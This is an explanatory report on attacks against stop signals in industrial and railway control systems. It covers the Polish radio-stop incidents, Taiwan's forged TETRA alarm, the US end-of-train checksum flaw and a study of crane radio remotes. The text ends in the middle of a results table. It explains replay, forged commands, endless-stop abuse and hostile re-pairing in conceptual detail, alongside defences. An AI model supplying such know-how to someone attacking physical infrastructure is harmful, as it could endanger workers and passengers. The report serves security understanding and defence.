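# Forged, jammed and spoofed stop signals in industrial safety and control systems

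## What is a stop signal, and in what ways can it be attacked?

A stop signal is any message, or loss of a message, that makes a machine or industrial process halt. Trains, cranes, factory robots, chemical plants and power grids all use them. The signal may come from a person pressing a button, an instrument measuring too high a pressure, or a distant control room. The stop channel is the signal's whole path, from the person or sensor that starts it to the part that cuts power or halts work. Safety engineers have long studied how stop channels fail by accident. Deliberate interference is a separate problem, because an attacker may want to halt a machine that should run or keep one running that should halt.

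### The path of a stop

In a process plant, the safety instrumented system (SIS) carries out automatic stops. It consists of sensors, a controller and valves or switches, all separate from normal control. When a measurement passes a limit, the SIS brings the plant to a safe state, in which operators can leave the process without harm following. Lundteigen and Rausand (2018), in *Chapter 1. Introduction*, a set of lecture slides from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, divide each safety function into three parts. A sensor measures a physical quantity or detects a command, such as the press of a pushbutton. A logic solver, which may be a bank of relays or a small industrial computer, compares the signal with a preset limit. A final element then acts: a valve closes, a circuit breaker opens or a brake grips.

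One of their examples is a system that protects a pipeline that could not withstand the highest pressure its source can deliver. Transmitters on the pipe convert the pressure into an electric current. A transmitter that covers 10 to 20 bar sends 4 milliamps at the bottom of its range and 20 at the top, so a current of zero means a fault rather than a very low pressure. The logic solver compares the readings of several transmitters. If enough of them are too high, electronic switches act on a solenoid (an electromagnet that moves a small hydraulic valve), and the hydraulics shut the main valve. Every part has to work for the shutdown to succeed, and the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, warns in its technical guidance on control systems that the actuator, which moves the final valve or switch, is frequently the least reliable.

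Stops differ in who or what triggers them. A person triggers an emergency stop, usually by pressing a button. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, requires the device to be quick to reach, to work in every operating mode and to halt the hazardous process as fast as possible without adding new risks. The stop must hold until someone deliberately releases the device, and releasing it must not restart the machine, only allow a restart. Under the same rules, an emergency stop can back up guards and other safeguards but cannot replace them.

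A trip is an automatic shutdown by a safety system or the opening of a circuit breaker, and it needs no person to trigger it. Plants use trips partly because people are unreliable in an emergency. HSE puts the typical chance that an operator fails to take the correct action at one in ten, or one in a hundred where designers have taken exceptional care. Many trips go unused for long periods. Lundteigen and Rausand class the emergency shutdown system of a process plant among the functions that face a real demand less than once a year.

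A remote stop command travels from a control centre over a network. The *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), from the US standards institute NIST, describes a rail control centre that collects the status of trains and signals and issues commands, for instance to stop a train before it enters a section that is flooded or occupied by another train. The link between a control centre and its field sites may be radio, telephone line, cable or satellite. The stop channel then runs through places that no fence or locked cabinet protects, and it may belong to the ordinary control system rather than to an SIS.

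Designers also let more people stop a machine than start it. Where a machine has several control positions, the European Union's regulation requires that using one lock out the others, except for stop controls. This makes sense when the concern is that an operator might not reach a button in time, but it also means that stop is often the least restricted command.

### De-energise to trip

Most safety systems follow a principle called "de-energise to trip". The machine runs only while it receives power or a signal, and it stops when that supply is lost. HSE gives the example of a valve with a spring-return actuator. Power or air pressure holds the valve open against the spring, and the spring shuts it when that supply is lost. A cut wire, blown fuse or burst air hose therefore has the same effect as a deliberate stop.

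This guards against a missed stop, which is when a stop is ordered or needed but does not happen. Foord and Howard (2008), in *Energise or De-Energise to Trip?*, say the principle is long established because of the danger of common cause failures, in which one event disables several parts at once. The plainest example is a power cut, which can upset a chemical process and also remove the electricity that a powered safety valve needs to close. A spring can close the valve without electricity. According to Brightmine's *Lessons from Grangemouth*, several substations at the Grangemouth refinery complex in Scotland lost power on the evening of 29 May 2000, and an emergency shutdown of the refinery and the chemical plants followed.

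Fail-safe design also makes a system easier to stop. An attacker only has to cause an interruption, without understanding the controller or imitating a command. Accidental interruptions can have the same effect, and *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* describes proneness to untimely stops as a possible side-effect of fail-safe design.

Redundancy can also make false stops more likely. If a pipeline has two shutdown valves and either one can close it, the pipeline still shuts when one valve sticks open, but a fault that closes either valve stops the flow. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Chapter 12. Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the general rule. A system that acts when at least *k* of its *n* channels call for action can lose *n − k* channels and still stop on demand, and *k − 1* channels can misfire without causing a stop. If one of two channels is enough,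 the system can tolerate one lost channel but no misfires. Requiring two of three lets it tolerate one lost channel or one misfire, which makes this arrangement a common compromise. This protection works best when channels fail independently, but an attacker who can deceive one sensor may be able to deceive all three. NIST cautions that redundancy may not be enough against a malicious attack.

Some processes cannot rely on the loss of power for safety. HSE distinguishes passive protection, such as isolating a plant or removing its power, from active protection, in which something must keep working, such as a pump that delivers emergency cooling or a system that injects a chemical inhibitor into a runaway reaction. In *Electrical power systems*, HSE asks that hazardous installations fail to a safe state when power is lost, but accepts that some must keep their power to stay safe. The safe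 state can also be hard to identify. Lundteigen and Rausand ask their students whether it is always safe to stop a train or turn off an aircraft's engine.

The opposite arrangement, "energise to trip", sends power to cause the stop. Foord and Howard argue in *Energise to trip?* that the choice between the two is less clear-cut than the traditional view, in which de-energising favours safety and energising favours availability. Energise-to-trip systems can work, though they are more complex and offer more ways to make a mistake, and some systems labelled de-energise-to-trip contain parts that need power to act. Many trips act on a high sensor reading, but a broken transmitter tends to give a low one, so the failure can look like normal operation unless separate diagnostics catch it. One remedy is a transmitter whose signal falls as the measured quantity rises, so that its failure causes a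 trip, but staff can more easily misread such an instrument or maintain it wrongly.

### False stops and missed stops

A false stop is one that no authorized person ordered and no real danger required. The opposite error, a missed stop, causes a different kind of harm.

A false stop interrupts production, and Lundteigen and Rausand describe several less obvious harms. Shutdown and start-up put heavy stress on equipment, and restarting carries hazards that steady operation does not. A false stop can also be dangerous in itself: an airbag may inflate while the car is moving, or a valve may close on the outlet of a vessel that separates oil and gas while the inflow continues. On a power grid, the damage can spread. NIST describes a scenario in which a disrupted communications network leads operators to take a large generator offline, the lost supply unbalances the grid, and blackouts reach refineries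 and water treatment works.

Repeated false stops also make staff trust the system less. Safety controllers commonly include overrides so that technicians can test or repair a sensor without halting the plant, and HSE expects managers to authorise, record and review every use. Staff who no longer believe an alarm have a motive to bypass it, and if they do, the plant may fail to stop when a real hazard occurs.

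A missed stop causes more direct harm than a false one, such as when a robot strikes a worker, a vessel bursts, or a fire pump never starts. It is also harder to anticipate, because a defect that prevents a stop may stay hidden until the stop is needed, whereas a false stop is visible within seconds. HSE's *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* explains that the probability that such a defect is present grows over time until a test reveals it, and that some tests miss certain defects because the plant is running or because the test would destroy the part. An attacker who quietly disables a stop channel can benefit from the same delay.

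Safety standards treat the two errors differently. Lundteigen and Rausand report that IEC 61508, the general international standard for functional safety (making protective systems work despite faults), classifies an unneeded activation as a "safe failure" because it normally leaves the equipment in its safe state. OREDA, a source of reliability data for the oil and gas industry, classifies the same event as critical because it halts production. The "safe failure" label is reasonable for random faults but fits poorly when an attacker can choose when the stop happens and repeat it at will.

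### Five kinds of attack

In forgery, an attacker creates a message that the receiver accepts as genuine. In replay, the attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later, without needing to understand it. Jamming uses interference to block genuine messages on a radio link. Tampering with the controller changes the program or settings that turn an input into a stop, as attackers attempted with the Triton malware at an industrial plant in 2017. False sensor data causes the controller to act on incorrect readings, even though the controller and its program are intact.

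The effect of the last kind of attack can also occur by accident. Lundteigen and Rausand mention fire detectors that respond to reflected sunlight or to the flame of a welder's torch. In both cases the electronics work as designed, but the plant stops anyway. An attacker would try to cause such a stop deliberately, or to prevent a needed one by keeping the reading normal while the real pressure climbs.

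Each of the five can cause either error, depending on how the stop channel works.

| Attack | How it can cause a false stop | How it can cause a missed stop |
|---|---|---|
| Forgery | The attacker sends a fake stop command | The attacker sends a fake "keep running" or "all clear" message |
| Replay | The attacker resends a recorded stop | The attacker resends a recorded "keep running" message |
| Jamming | The machine treats silence as a stop | The machine stops only if a command arrives |
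| Tampering with the controller | New instructions order a stop without cause | New instructions ignore the limit or the button |
| False sensor data | A false reading passes the limit | A false reading stays within the limit |

Jamming shows most clearly how much design matters. Interference will stop a remote-controlled crane that halts when its regular "keep running" message, or heartbeat, disappears, but a machine that runs until it receives the word "stop" will keep going. The European Union's regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically if no validation signal arrives within a set time. Such machinery must also respond only to signals from the intended control units, which is relevant to forged signals. For machinery in general, the regulation requires safety-critical software and data to be protected against intentional corruption. It also requires control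 systems to withstand "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties", where appropriate to the circumstances and risks. It does not prescribe a technique for meeting these requirements.

### Checksums, authentication codes and freshness

A toy message can illustrate the usual techniques against forgery and replay. Suppose a control room sends "STOP 7" to halt crane number 7. Radio noise might turn the 7 into a 9 and halt the wrong crane, so the sender adds a checksum, a number that anyone can calculate from the message. In this example, the checksum is the sum of each letter's place in the alphabet (S is 19, T is 20, O is 15 and P is 16) and the crane's number. The total is 77, so the sender transmits "STOP 7, 77". If the message arrives as "STOP 9, 77", the receiver calculates 79 instead of 77 and discards the message.

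The checksum is useless against an attacker. Anyone who wants to stop crane 9 can do the same addition and send "STOP 9, 79". Practical checksums use better arithmetic and catch many more accidental errors, but the formula isn't secret, so a forger can use it as easily as the legitimate sender.

A message authentication code closes this gap with a secret key that only the sender and the receiver hold. The sender feeds the message and the key into a mathematical function, which produces a short string, say "QK47". The receiver repeats the calculation with its own copy of the key and compares the results. Without the key, an attacker cannot work out the right string for "STOP 9", even after seeing many valid messages, and the codes used in practice are too long to guess. Authentication means checking that a message comes from its claimed source and that nobody altered it on the way.

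An authenticated message can still be an old one. If the attacker records "STOP 7, QK47" on Monday and transmits it on Tuesday, the code is still correct, because neither the message nor the key has changed. The receiver also needs proof that the message is new, a property called freshness. The simplest method is to include a counter in the message, as in "STOP 7, message 212", and calculate the code over all of it. The receiver stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any message whose number is not higher, including a second copy of message 212. If the attacker changes the number to 213, the code no longer matches.

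A counter alone does not prevent every replay. An attacker can jam message 212, a valid stop, while recording it, so that the receiver never sees that number. The attacker can then send the recording later, and the receiver will accept it if no higher-numbered message has arrived in between. A time stamp limits how long the recording stays usable, as does a one-time number that the receiver issues and the sender must return, provided that the number expires.

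None of this helps if jamming keeps the message from arriving, if a sensor sends a false measurement with a valid code, or if an attacker has already changed the program that acts on the message. Authentication can also cause missed stops, because a receiver with an outdated key, or with a counter ahead of the sender's, will reject a genuine order to stop.

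## How did forged radio signals stop trains in Poland and Taiwan?

Poland's railways have long relied on a stop signal with no secret key, counter or time stamp. In August 2023, unauthorized people used it to halt dozens of trains. In April 2026, a student in Taiwan allegedly stopped high-speed trains over a digital radio network whose operator believed only trained staff could raise an alarm. American freight trains have a comparable weakness, though no one is known to have exploited it in an attack.

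### Poland's radio-stop

The Polish signal, known as radio-stop, is a fixed sequence of tones sent over the railway's analogue voice radio. When a locomotive's receiver detects the sequence, it triggers the emergency brake. A driver or dispatcher who learns of an obstruction can therefore halt every train in range with one transmission, without knowing which trains are nearby. Because the sequence is fixed and does not identify the sender, anyone can issue a valid stop command by generating the tones or replaying a recording of them. Adding a cryptographic key would mean replacing the receivers, which recognise tones but cannot check a code.

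The Ukrainian transport portal CFTS reports that an unauthorised signal stopped more than 20 trains around Szczecin, in the north-west, at about 23:30 on 25 August 2023. Traffic resumed at around 02:00. On 27 August, someone used the signal twice around midday on the line between Sokółka and Szepietowo, in the north-east, and stopped four passenger trains and three freight trains. A similar incident disrupted the line between Białogard and Runowo Pomorskie, near the Baltic coast. Police arrested two men, aged 24 and 29. Reuters' *Poland investigates further cases of railway disruptions* (2023) reports that one was a serving police officer, and that unauthorised signals stopped another 25 trains in four regions on 29 August, two days after the arrests.

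The known facts fit pranks as well as sabotage. Sabotage was an obvious suspicion because much of the West's aid to Ukraine crosses Poland by rail. CFTS also lists three serious accidents on 24 August alone, including the derailment of a passenger train in Białystok, but reports no link between them and the radio signals. The signals continued after the arrests and reached four regions in a day, so several people were probably transmitting, but they could equally have been copycats or members of an organised campaign. The method doesn't show who was responsible either, because it requires neither a state's resources nor access to the railway's computers.

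Poland's Internal Security Agency, ABW (2025), announced the arrest on 3 April 2025 of a 57-year-old man who had used radio-stop for more than a year to halt trains on bridges in Wrocław. The agency and the police took several months to find him and caught him in the act. A court ordered three months' detention.

ABW says that the man created a risk of a large-scale transport disaster. Ireneusz Merchel, then head of PKP PLK, the state company that runs the tracks, was less alarmed by such signals. He argued in Radio Kraków's *Wymiana urządzeń radio stop zajmie polskim liniom kolejowym jeszcze rok* that radio-stop exists to prevent danger and that a false signal delays trains by only a few minutes. He said the dispatcher and the driver contact each other at once, and the trains move on if nobody in the area had reason to send the signal. Merchel was defending his own company's system, and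 staff had adopted this routine as false signals multiplied. Near Szczecin in 2023, the interruption had lasted about two and a half hours. His argument works for a train that stops briefly on open track, but it is weaker for one on a bridge, where passengers cannot easily get off if something else goes wrong.

PKP PLK is responding by switching to digital radio. In Radio Kraków's *PKP PLK nieuzasadnione użycie sygnałów radio stop nie generuje zagrożeń dla ludzi*, Merchel says that the wave of false signals led the company to speed up the replacement of analogue equipment, at a total cost of about 200 million złoty, with train operators paying most of it. Every company that runs trains has to take part. When Radio Kraków reported on the schedule, the operators still had to replace 42 percent of their devices, and the work was due to take another year. The old signal evidently still stopped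 trains in Wrocław in the spring of 2025.

Merchel expected the change to make unauthorised stops much harder. It may, but digital radio does not by itself prove who is transmitting.

### One alarm and four trains in Taiwan

Taiwan High Speed Rail's staff radios use TETRA (Terrestrial Trunked Radio), a European standard for digital radio networks. Its best-known users are police and emergency services. *All cops are broadcasting* (Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels), the first detailed public analysis of TETRA's security, also lists airports, container terminals, pipelines, and electricity and water utilities as users.

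On 7 October 2026 prosecutors in Taoyuan indicted a 23-year-old student and a 20-year-old friend. The article *高鐵無線電系統遭入侵釀多班列車急煞 2駭客遭訴主嫌男大生求刑2年*, on the Taiwanese news site UDN, gives the prosecutors' account, which a court has yet to test. The friend supplied a handset and the network's settings, and the student programmed the handset with them. On the evening of 5 April the student guessed a valid user identity and joined the network at 22:27. At 23:23, on a bus near Taichung's high-speed station, he held down the alarm key for three seconds. The handset sent a General Alarm, and a computer at the control centre automatically forwarded it to drivers near the sender. According to the prosecutors, the network had no way to check whether a user was authorised.

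Early reports differed on how many trains stopped and for how long. Shan's *Student who allegedly disrupted rail network on bail* (2026) reports that three trains made emergency stops, while Focus Taiwan's *Student indicted over false alarm that halted high-speed rail trains* (2026) reports four. The fourth train was empty and returning from service. RTL-SDR's *Student Arrested in Taiwan for using SDR and Handheld Radios* reports that the four trains stood for 48 minutes, but in the indictment 48 minutes is the sum of the four delays, an average of 12 minutes per train. Normal service resumed at 23:43, 20 minutes after the alarm.

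Accounts of the braking vary too. 聯合新聞網's *高鐵無線電遭駭急煞後 鐵道局、高鐵公司4招防再犯* says that the control centre told the trains to stop. According to the indictment, the computer passed on the alarm automatically and the drivers then braked by hand. A person therefore had to act on the forged alarm before the trains braked, but had little chance to question it because safety rules required an immediate stop, according to 聯合新聞網's *無線電盜接案 高鐵增設監控巡檢機制、系統身分加密驗證* (2026).

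Whether the student meant to send the alarm is still in dispute. Thubron's *A student halted multiple Taiwan bullet trains* reports the claim by the student's lawyer that it was an accident, and 三立新聞網's *男大生駭無線電害高鐵急停 鐵道局調查結果「抓出3缺失」高鐵：已改善* presents an accidental press as the result of the investigation. The prosecutors say that he acted out of curiosity about radio technology, and they want a two-year prison sentence. The three-second press makes an accident less likely, though a key can stay pressed in a bag or pocket. The programmed handset and the guessed identity are much harder to explain as accidents.

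Shan reports that the control centre called the sender back and got contradictory answers before the person ended the conversation. Staff inspected the line and found it safe. They also checked the company's handsets and found none missing, so they suspected an outsider and went to the police within hours.

The company was surprised that an outsider could do this. *高鐵無線電遭「盜接」導致停駛延誤 交通部：1個月內檢討* (黃, 2026) quotes it as saying that an alarm requires a special verification procedure and that even its own employees cannot raise one without training. The prosecutors, however, say the alarm was raised by holding down a key for three seconds.

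Legislators spoke of seven verification steps, and Domino Theory's *Taiwan High Speed Rail Breach Reveals Critical Infrastructure Vulnerabilities* says that the student got past all seven and that the encryption keys had reportedly gone 19 years without an update. The claim about the keys seems to be a legislator's question repeated as fact. In *高鐵無線電遭「盜接」告警釀3列車急煞！ 檢方、交通部調查* (黃, 2026), a legislator says that the radio system dates from 2007 and asks whether anyone has changed its codes since. The head of the Railway Bureau, Taiwan's rail regulator, replies that the company reviews them regularly and updates them as needed. The Next Web relays two other theories from RTL-SDR, a broken encryption algorithm and keys that nobody had set to change, but both are speculation. If the settings came from a friend and the identity from a guess, as the prosecutors say, the student may not have had to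 break any encryption.

The Railway Bureau inspected the company on 8 May. Its three findings concerned the monitoring of handsets, the management of their identity numbers, and the rules for storing and issuing them. UDN lists what the company then did:

- It added a function that detects when the same identity registers in two different places within a short time.
- It recalled every handset, replaced the identity numbers with random ones and encrypted the settings so that others cannot simply read them out.
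- It revised its rules for looking after the handsets and told employees to follow them.

Random numbers are much harder to guess. The detection function works only if the genuine handset is also switched on, and it finds an impostor only after they have joined the network. Neither measure requires a radio to prove its identity. The company says it is adding a cryptographic identity check to the existing system, and the Bureau has also advised it to consider stronger authentication.

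According to 黃, Taiwan's Transportation Safety Board told reporters that the incident did not qualify for mandatory reporting, which covers events such as fires, derailments, collisions and signal violations. Some safety standards similarly class an unneeded stop as a "safe failure". A regulator that doesn't require railways to report such stops may never learn how often forged ones occur.

### What TETRA authentication leaves open

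Checking a radio's identity may not be enough to prevent forged signals. In November 2026 Midnight Blue, the Dutch security company where Meijer, Bokslag and Wetzels did their earlier study, published the first part of an analysis of the Taiwan incident. According to the summary in OffSeq's *A primer on TETRA mission-critical radio network authentication flaws* (2026), TETRA's network authentication does not guarantee that an individual message is authentic and unaltered, and base stations do not require a radio to authenticate again when it moves from one cell of the network to the next.

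Suppose, as a simplified example, that handset 41 tries to join a network. The network sends it a random number, the handset combines the number with its secret key, and the network checks the answer. An impostor without the key fails this test. Replaying an earlier answer fails too, because the number is different each time. Once handset 41 has passed, the network accepts messages labelled "41". If those messages carry no authentication code of their own, only the label connects an alarm to the handset, so an attacker who can send a message with that label does not have to pass the test. Movement between cells makes this easier, because a new base station will accept "41" based on a test that took place elsewhere.

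A message authentication code on every alarm would prevent forgery, with a counter or time stamp to stop attackers from replaying old alarms. Encryption does not necessarily prevent forgery, because it can hide a message's contents without proving who sent it.

According to the summary, attackers could inject both voice and data. The greatest concern is networks that carry commands to industrial equipment, and settings such as airports, harbours and civil defence siren systems, where a false alarm can disrupt operations. The summary describes the Taiwan incident as a mild example.

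By the prosecutors' account, the student did not need to exploit this weakness. If the network could not tell authorised users from others, a working identity check would probably have stopped his handset from joining. The company's new identity check may therefore prevent a repeat of the April incident, but if it checks users only when they join, and not each message, individual messages could still be forged.

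### The checksum on American freight trains

A freight train in the United States carries a radio unit, called an end-of-train device, on its last car. It sends data to a second device in the locomotive and can receive brake commands from it. Air brakes respond to a drop in pressure, which takes time to travel along a long train. A radio command lets the rear start braking without waiting for the pressure drop to reach it.

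In July 2025 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, warned that this link relies on a checksum, which a forger can calculate as easily as the alphabet sum in the crane example. An attacker could use a software-defined radio, which leaves most of the signal processing to a computer, to send brake commands that the rear device would accept. Luczak's *CISA Issues EoT, HoT Device Advisory* quotes the agency's warning that this could cause a sudden stop or brake failure. The American weakness is potentially more serious than the other two, because a forged radio-stop or General Alarm can only halt a train.

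So far the danger is theoretical. CIRCL's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol Weak Authentication* (2025), a vulnerability database entry from the week of the advisory, credits Neil Smith and Eric Reuter with reporting the problem and lists exploitation as "none". CISA rated the problem's severity at 8.1 out of 10. In the blog post *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol* (2025), mbgsec complains that the scoring system lowers the score because the attacker has to be nearby. The complaint is fair, since a railway cannot keep strangers away from thousands of miles of track.

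The industry knew about the weakness for 20 years, according to the headline of SecurityWeek's *Train Brakes Can Be Hacked Over Radio*. Particle.news' *CISA Issues CVE for Freight Train Braking Flaw*, a digest of other outlets' coverage, says that Smith first reported it to the government in 2012, and that the Association of American Railroads, the industry's trade body, declined to patch the existing system and intends to introduce a replacement by 2027. The refusal and the 2027 date rest on this second-hand account. The advisory, as quoted by mbgsec, confirms that the association is pursuing new equipment and protocols and that the standards committees know about the problem.

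Device makers can do little in the meantime. Siemens, which makes some of the equipment, says that the flaw lies in the shared protocol and that no software fix is planned. If only one manufacturer added authentication, its devices would no longer work with anyone else's.

### How the three compare

| | Poland | Taiwan | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Every train that receives the tones | Trains near the sender, which the operator's own network alerts | A train whose rear device is within radio range |
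| Cost to the attacker | A transmitter and knowledge of the tones | A handset, the network's settings and a valid identity | A software-defined radio and knowledge of the protocol |
| Human check before braking | None | A driver, who has to brake at once | None |
| Time to recover | About two and a half hours near Szczecin; later, a few minutes | 20 minutes | No known attack |

The attack in Taiwan took the most preparation and stopped the fewest trains. Even modest obstacles probably help, although the late hour must also have limited the number of trains on the line. But the network also helped the attacker, because a single handset only had to reach the nearest base station, and the operator's equipment then delivered the alarm to the drivers.

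Recovery depended on how quickly staff could rule out a real emergency. Polish dispatchers can ask people in the area whether there is one. In Taiwan, only the forger could have explained the alarm, so staff had to inspect the line.

### Should anyone be able to stop a train?

There are serious reasons to let a stop signal work without authentication. A track worker who finds a broken rail may have seconds to act, and may be using a borrowed radio or work for a contractor whose handsets lack the latest keys. Every check adds a way for a genuine stop to fail, and a missed stop can kill people, while a false one usually delays trains by minutes. European machinery rules keep stop controls available at every control position for similar reasons.

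Suppose, for illustration, that a railway has 500 genuine emergency stops a year and that authentication wrongly rejects one in 10,000, or one every 20 years on average. If one in ten rejected stops led to a collision, authentication would cause a collision about every 200 years. Many railways might accept that risk to end forged stops. But this estimate assumes that failures are independent. An expired key or a faulty update could disable every handset on the same day, and shared radio systems do fail, as Germany's did in June 2026. A railway that wants authentication therefore also needs a way to stop trains when authentication fails.

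The argument for openness justifies letting every railway worker stop a train, but not letting everyone with a transmitter do so. A handset can store its own key and add the authentication code automatically, so the worker still only presses a button. This is easier for Taiwan's operator, which controls its handsets and has already recalled them all once, than for Poland, where many companies share the tracks. The argument barely applies to American freight trains, because only a train's own locomotive has a legitimate reason to send brake commands to its rear device.

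Openness also becomes riskier the more often people abuse it, because staff who have seen many false stops will be tempted to ask questions before they brake. Merchel's routine is safer because the train stops first and the dispatcher checks afterwards. A railway could combine this with authentication by obeying every stop signal but releasing trains sooner when the signal carries no valid code and nobody nearby reports a danger. A genuine warning from a worker with a faulty handset would still halt the train, and staff would still have to look for its cause. This compromise would shorten each false stop, but someone like the man in Wrocław could go on causing them until the police found him.

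## How can a crane's radio remote be copied or taken over?

Many crane operators work from the ground with a radio remote, and its stop button works only if the receiver on the crane accepts the message. Forged messages reach less far here than on a railway, but besides stopping the crane, they can make it swing or lower a load, or switch it back on after the operator has stopped it.

The main study of this problem began by chance in 2016, when a researcher at Trend Micro, a Japanese cybersecurity company, was having building work done at home. The researcher noticed that peaks on a radio monitor matched the movements of the crane overhead, according to the blog post *Radio Killed the Radio Stars*. Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues (2019), in *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications*, then reviewed documentation from 17 makers and attacked products from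 seven. They took apart remotes from Saga and Juuko in the laboratory and tested the other five makers' products, with permission, on working machines at places such as construction sites and factories. All seven makers' products accepted commands that had been recorded and replayed. SecurityWeek's *Old RF Protocols Expose Cranes to Remote Hacker Attacks* reports 14 real-world test locations, but this may be a misreading, because the study lists 14 devices, three of which were in the laboratory.

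### What a button press sends

The remote contains a transmitter, and the crane has a receiver wired to a set of relays, which are electrically operated switches. When the operator presses "up", the transmitter sends a short message, the receiver decodes it, and a relay switches on the hoist motor. A stop message opens two separate safety relays between the power source and all the other relays. This cuts power to the crane whatever the other relays are doing.

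Each message contains a pairing code, a command and usually a checksum. The pairing code is a number that the factory stores in both the transmitter and the receiver. Each receiver ignores messages with a different code, so several remotes of the same model can work side by side. The code identifies the intended receiver but isn't secret, since every message carries it and some units have it printed on the case.

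The makers also relied on outsiders not knowing their message formats. The equipment for studying and imitating radio signals was expensive when they designed these formats decades ago, but it no longer is. Saga's remotes all used the same checksum for a given command, so the team could copy it without working out the formula. Juuko scrambled its messages so weakly that the team recovered the pairing code from a single message. One maker promised in its manual that pairing would prevent other radio equipment from activating any function, but the team showed that it did not by replaying commands.

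Andersson and colleagues contradict themselves on whether makers encode the stop command differently from other commands. In one place they report no evidence of this, and in another they say their tests confirmed it. Special encoding would make little difference to security, because a recording reproduces a specially encoded message as well as any other.

### Replay, forgery and the endless stop

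An attacker can record a command from the remote with a software-defined radio, which costs between $100 and $2,000, and replay it later. The crane then repeats the operator's earlier movement at a time the attacker chooses. Lowering a load may have been safe when the operator did it, but an hour later it could kill someone standing underneath. The receivers lacked a freshness check, which would have rejected the recording because the command was not new.

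A fence around the site gives little protection. The team picked up signals while in a car as far as 300 metres away. In another trial, they watched a training video on YouTube to identify the brand of remote a steel manufacturer used, then observed its cranes' radio traffic from a public park across a freeway.

Attackers can also record the start command and replay it. In every case they tested, Andersson and colleagues could restart the machine after the operator had made an emergency stop, because the receivers accepted the recorded command as genuine.

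Command injection, the study's term for forging new commands, takes more preparation because the attacker has to understand the message format well enough to turn one command into another. That may mean buying the same model for $500 to $1,500 and studying it. The team did this with Saga's and Juuko's remotes. In one demonstration, their forged messages made a toy crane connected to a real industrial receiver pick up a load, turn and set it down. They also built a pocket-sized device for less than $40 that could turn an operator's "down" into "up". A version with a mobile connection cost about $60 and let an attacker leave it on site and control it from elsewhere. A message authentication code would have blocked these forgeries. The team did not test forged commands on the other five makers' products, where the evidence covers only replay.

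In emergency-stop abuse, the attacker repeatedly sends a recorded or forged stop command. The attack worked on products from six of the seven makers; the product tested from the seventh, Circuit Design, had no emergency stop. The safety relays stayed open, and the machine did not respond to its own remote. When the team pressed "start" on the genuine remote, the relays closed, but the next false stop immediately opened them again. Some products transmit a constant heartbeat to keep their radio channel occupied, but a slightly stronger or closer transmitter could still get through. Jamming could also halt many such machines, but in emergency-stop abuse the receiver gets a clear and apparently valid command.

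The crew would probably think the crane was broken. Andersson and colleagues note that these machines normally keep no log of commands, and that companies replace parts after an incident to get back to work quickly. A company could therefore suffer an attack and record it as a faulty receiver.

### Why a counter needs a key

Numbering the messages would prevent the simplest version of the endless stop. Suppose the operator presses stop at message number 57, and an attacker records "STOP, 57" and replays it repeatedly. If the receiver doesn't check the numbers, every copy opens the safety relays and the crane stays halted. But if it stores the last number it accepted, it can act on the original and reject the copies, and the operator can restart the crane with "START, 58".

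The counter alone does not stop a forger who can calculate the rest of the message. After hearing number 58, the forger sends "STOP, 59" with a correct checksum, and the crane halts again. If the counter is badly designed, the forger could also send "START, 9000". The receiver would then reject anything numbered below 9001, including a genuine emergency stop from the operator, whose remote has only reached 59.

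Designers can limit how far the number may jump, which rules out 9000 but still allows 59. An authentication code that covers the number as well as the command would block both forgeries.

Juuko's remote already sent a running number with each message, but the receiver didn't check it. Andersson and colleagues recommend that the receiver check both this number and the pairing code, and use the regular heartbeat messages to stay in step with the remote. That would defeat a simple replay, but a forger could still extract the pairing code from one message and supply the next number. The number also had only 256 possible values, so an old recording might become valid again after the count started over. They also suggest using spare room in each message for a longer number and a proper authentication code.

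Car keys and garage door openers commonly use a rolling code. For each press, the remote and the receiver derive a new code from a shared secret, and the receiver accepts each code only once. None of the industrial products the team inspected had a working rolling code. Andersson and colleagues suspect that industry was less aware of the risk, although it had more to lose. Car theft also gave key makers a strong commercial reason to act, whereas the study's scenarios of crane sabotage, theft and extortion are hypothetical.

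Rolling codes have weaknesses too. *RollBack* (2022) presents a replay attack on car keys that works no matter when the attacker made the recording. It cites RollJam, a $30 device for opening car and garage doors. Jamming a message while recording it defeats a rolling code, just as it defeats a counter.

### Replacing the remote or changing its program

Most makers let customers pair a new remote with a crane, either as a spare or to replace a broken one. Attackers can misuse this function to pair their own. On Saga's product, with pairing enabled, the receiver accepted a new remote for four minutes after being switched on. The team needed only a transmitter and a forged or recorded pairing message. The receiver then ignored the original remote until someone paired it again by hand, so the operator could no longer move or stop the crane by radio.

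This is more serious than an endless false stop, because the attacker can keep the crane running while the operator presses a button that no longer works. *Saga Radio SAGA1-L8B Remote Controller Forced-Pairing Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2018), from the Zero Day Initiative, Trend Micro's programme for reporting security flaws, confirms that the attack needs no action by the user. However, the units the team bought came with the function disabled, and the reseller said technicians would enable it on request. The number of cranes at risk therefore depends on how many customers asked to have it enabled.

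Saga's design made maintenance easier, because receivers are often hard to reach, such as at the top of a tower crane. Juuko, by contrast, required a technician to open the receiver and press a button. The team bypassed this step by reading the pairing code from one radio message and programming it into another remote, which the receiver could not distinguish from the original. Secure pairing therefore needs both a deliberate action at the receiver, perhaps over a short-range infrared link, and a secret that the remote never transmits openly.

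The last attack in the study changes the program or settings of the remote or receiver. Makers sell software and a cable for making these changes because customers want different buttons for different machines. Saga's and Juuko's software did not require users to identify themselves, and Telecrane's manual mentions no such step. Malware on the maintenance computer could disable buttons or change what they do. If it disabled the stop button, the operator might not find out until an emergency. It could also install altered firmware (the software stored inside the device) that misbehaves after a certain sequence of button presses. Saga's firmware checked itself for changes at startup, but an attacker who can replace the firmware can also replace that check.

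The makers could have required a login and made the device reject firmware they hadn't signed. CISA's advisory *GAIN Electronic Co. Ltd SAGA1-L Series*, named after Saga's maker, describes reprogramming as requiring physical access to the product. Andersson and colleagues think infecting a computer is enough if a technician later connects the device to it. They estimate that the attack would cost $5,000 to $50,000, far more than the others, but they found that 11 of the 17 makers ran their public websites on outdated, vulnerable software.

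The results by maker were as follows. "Not applicable" means that the product lacked the function that the attack misuses.

| Maker | Replay | Forged commands | Endless stop | Hostile re-pairing | Reprogramming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saga | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked | Worked |
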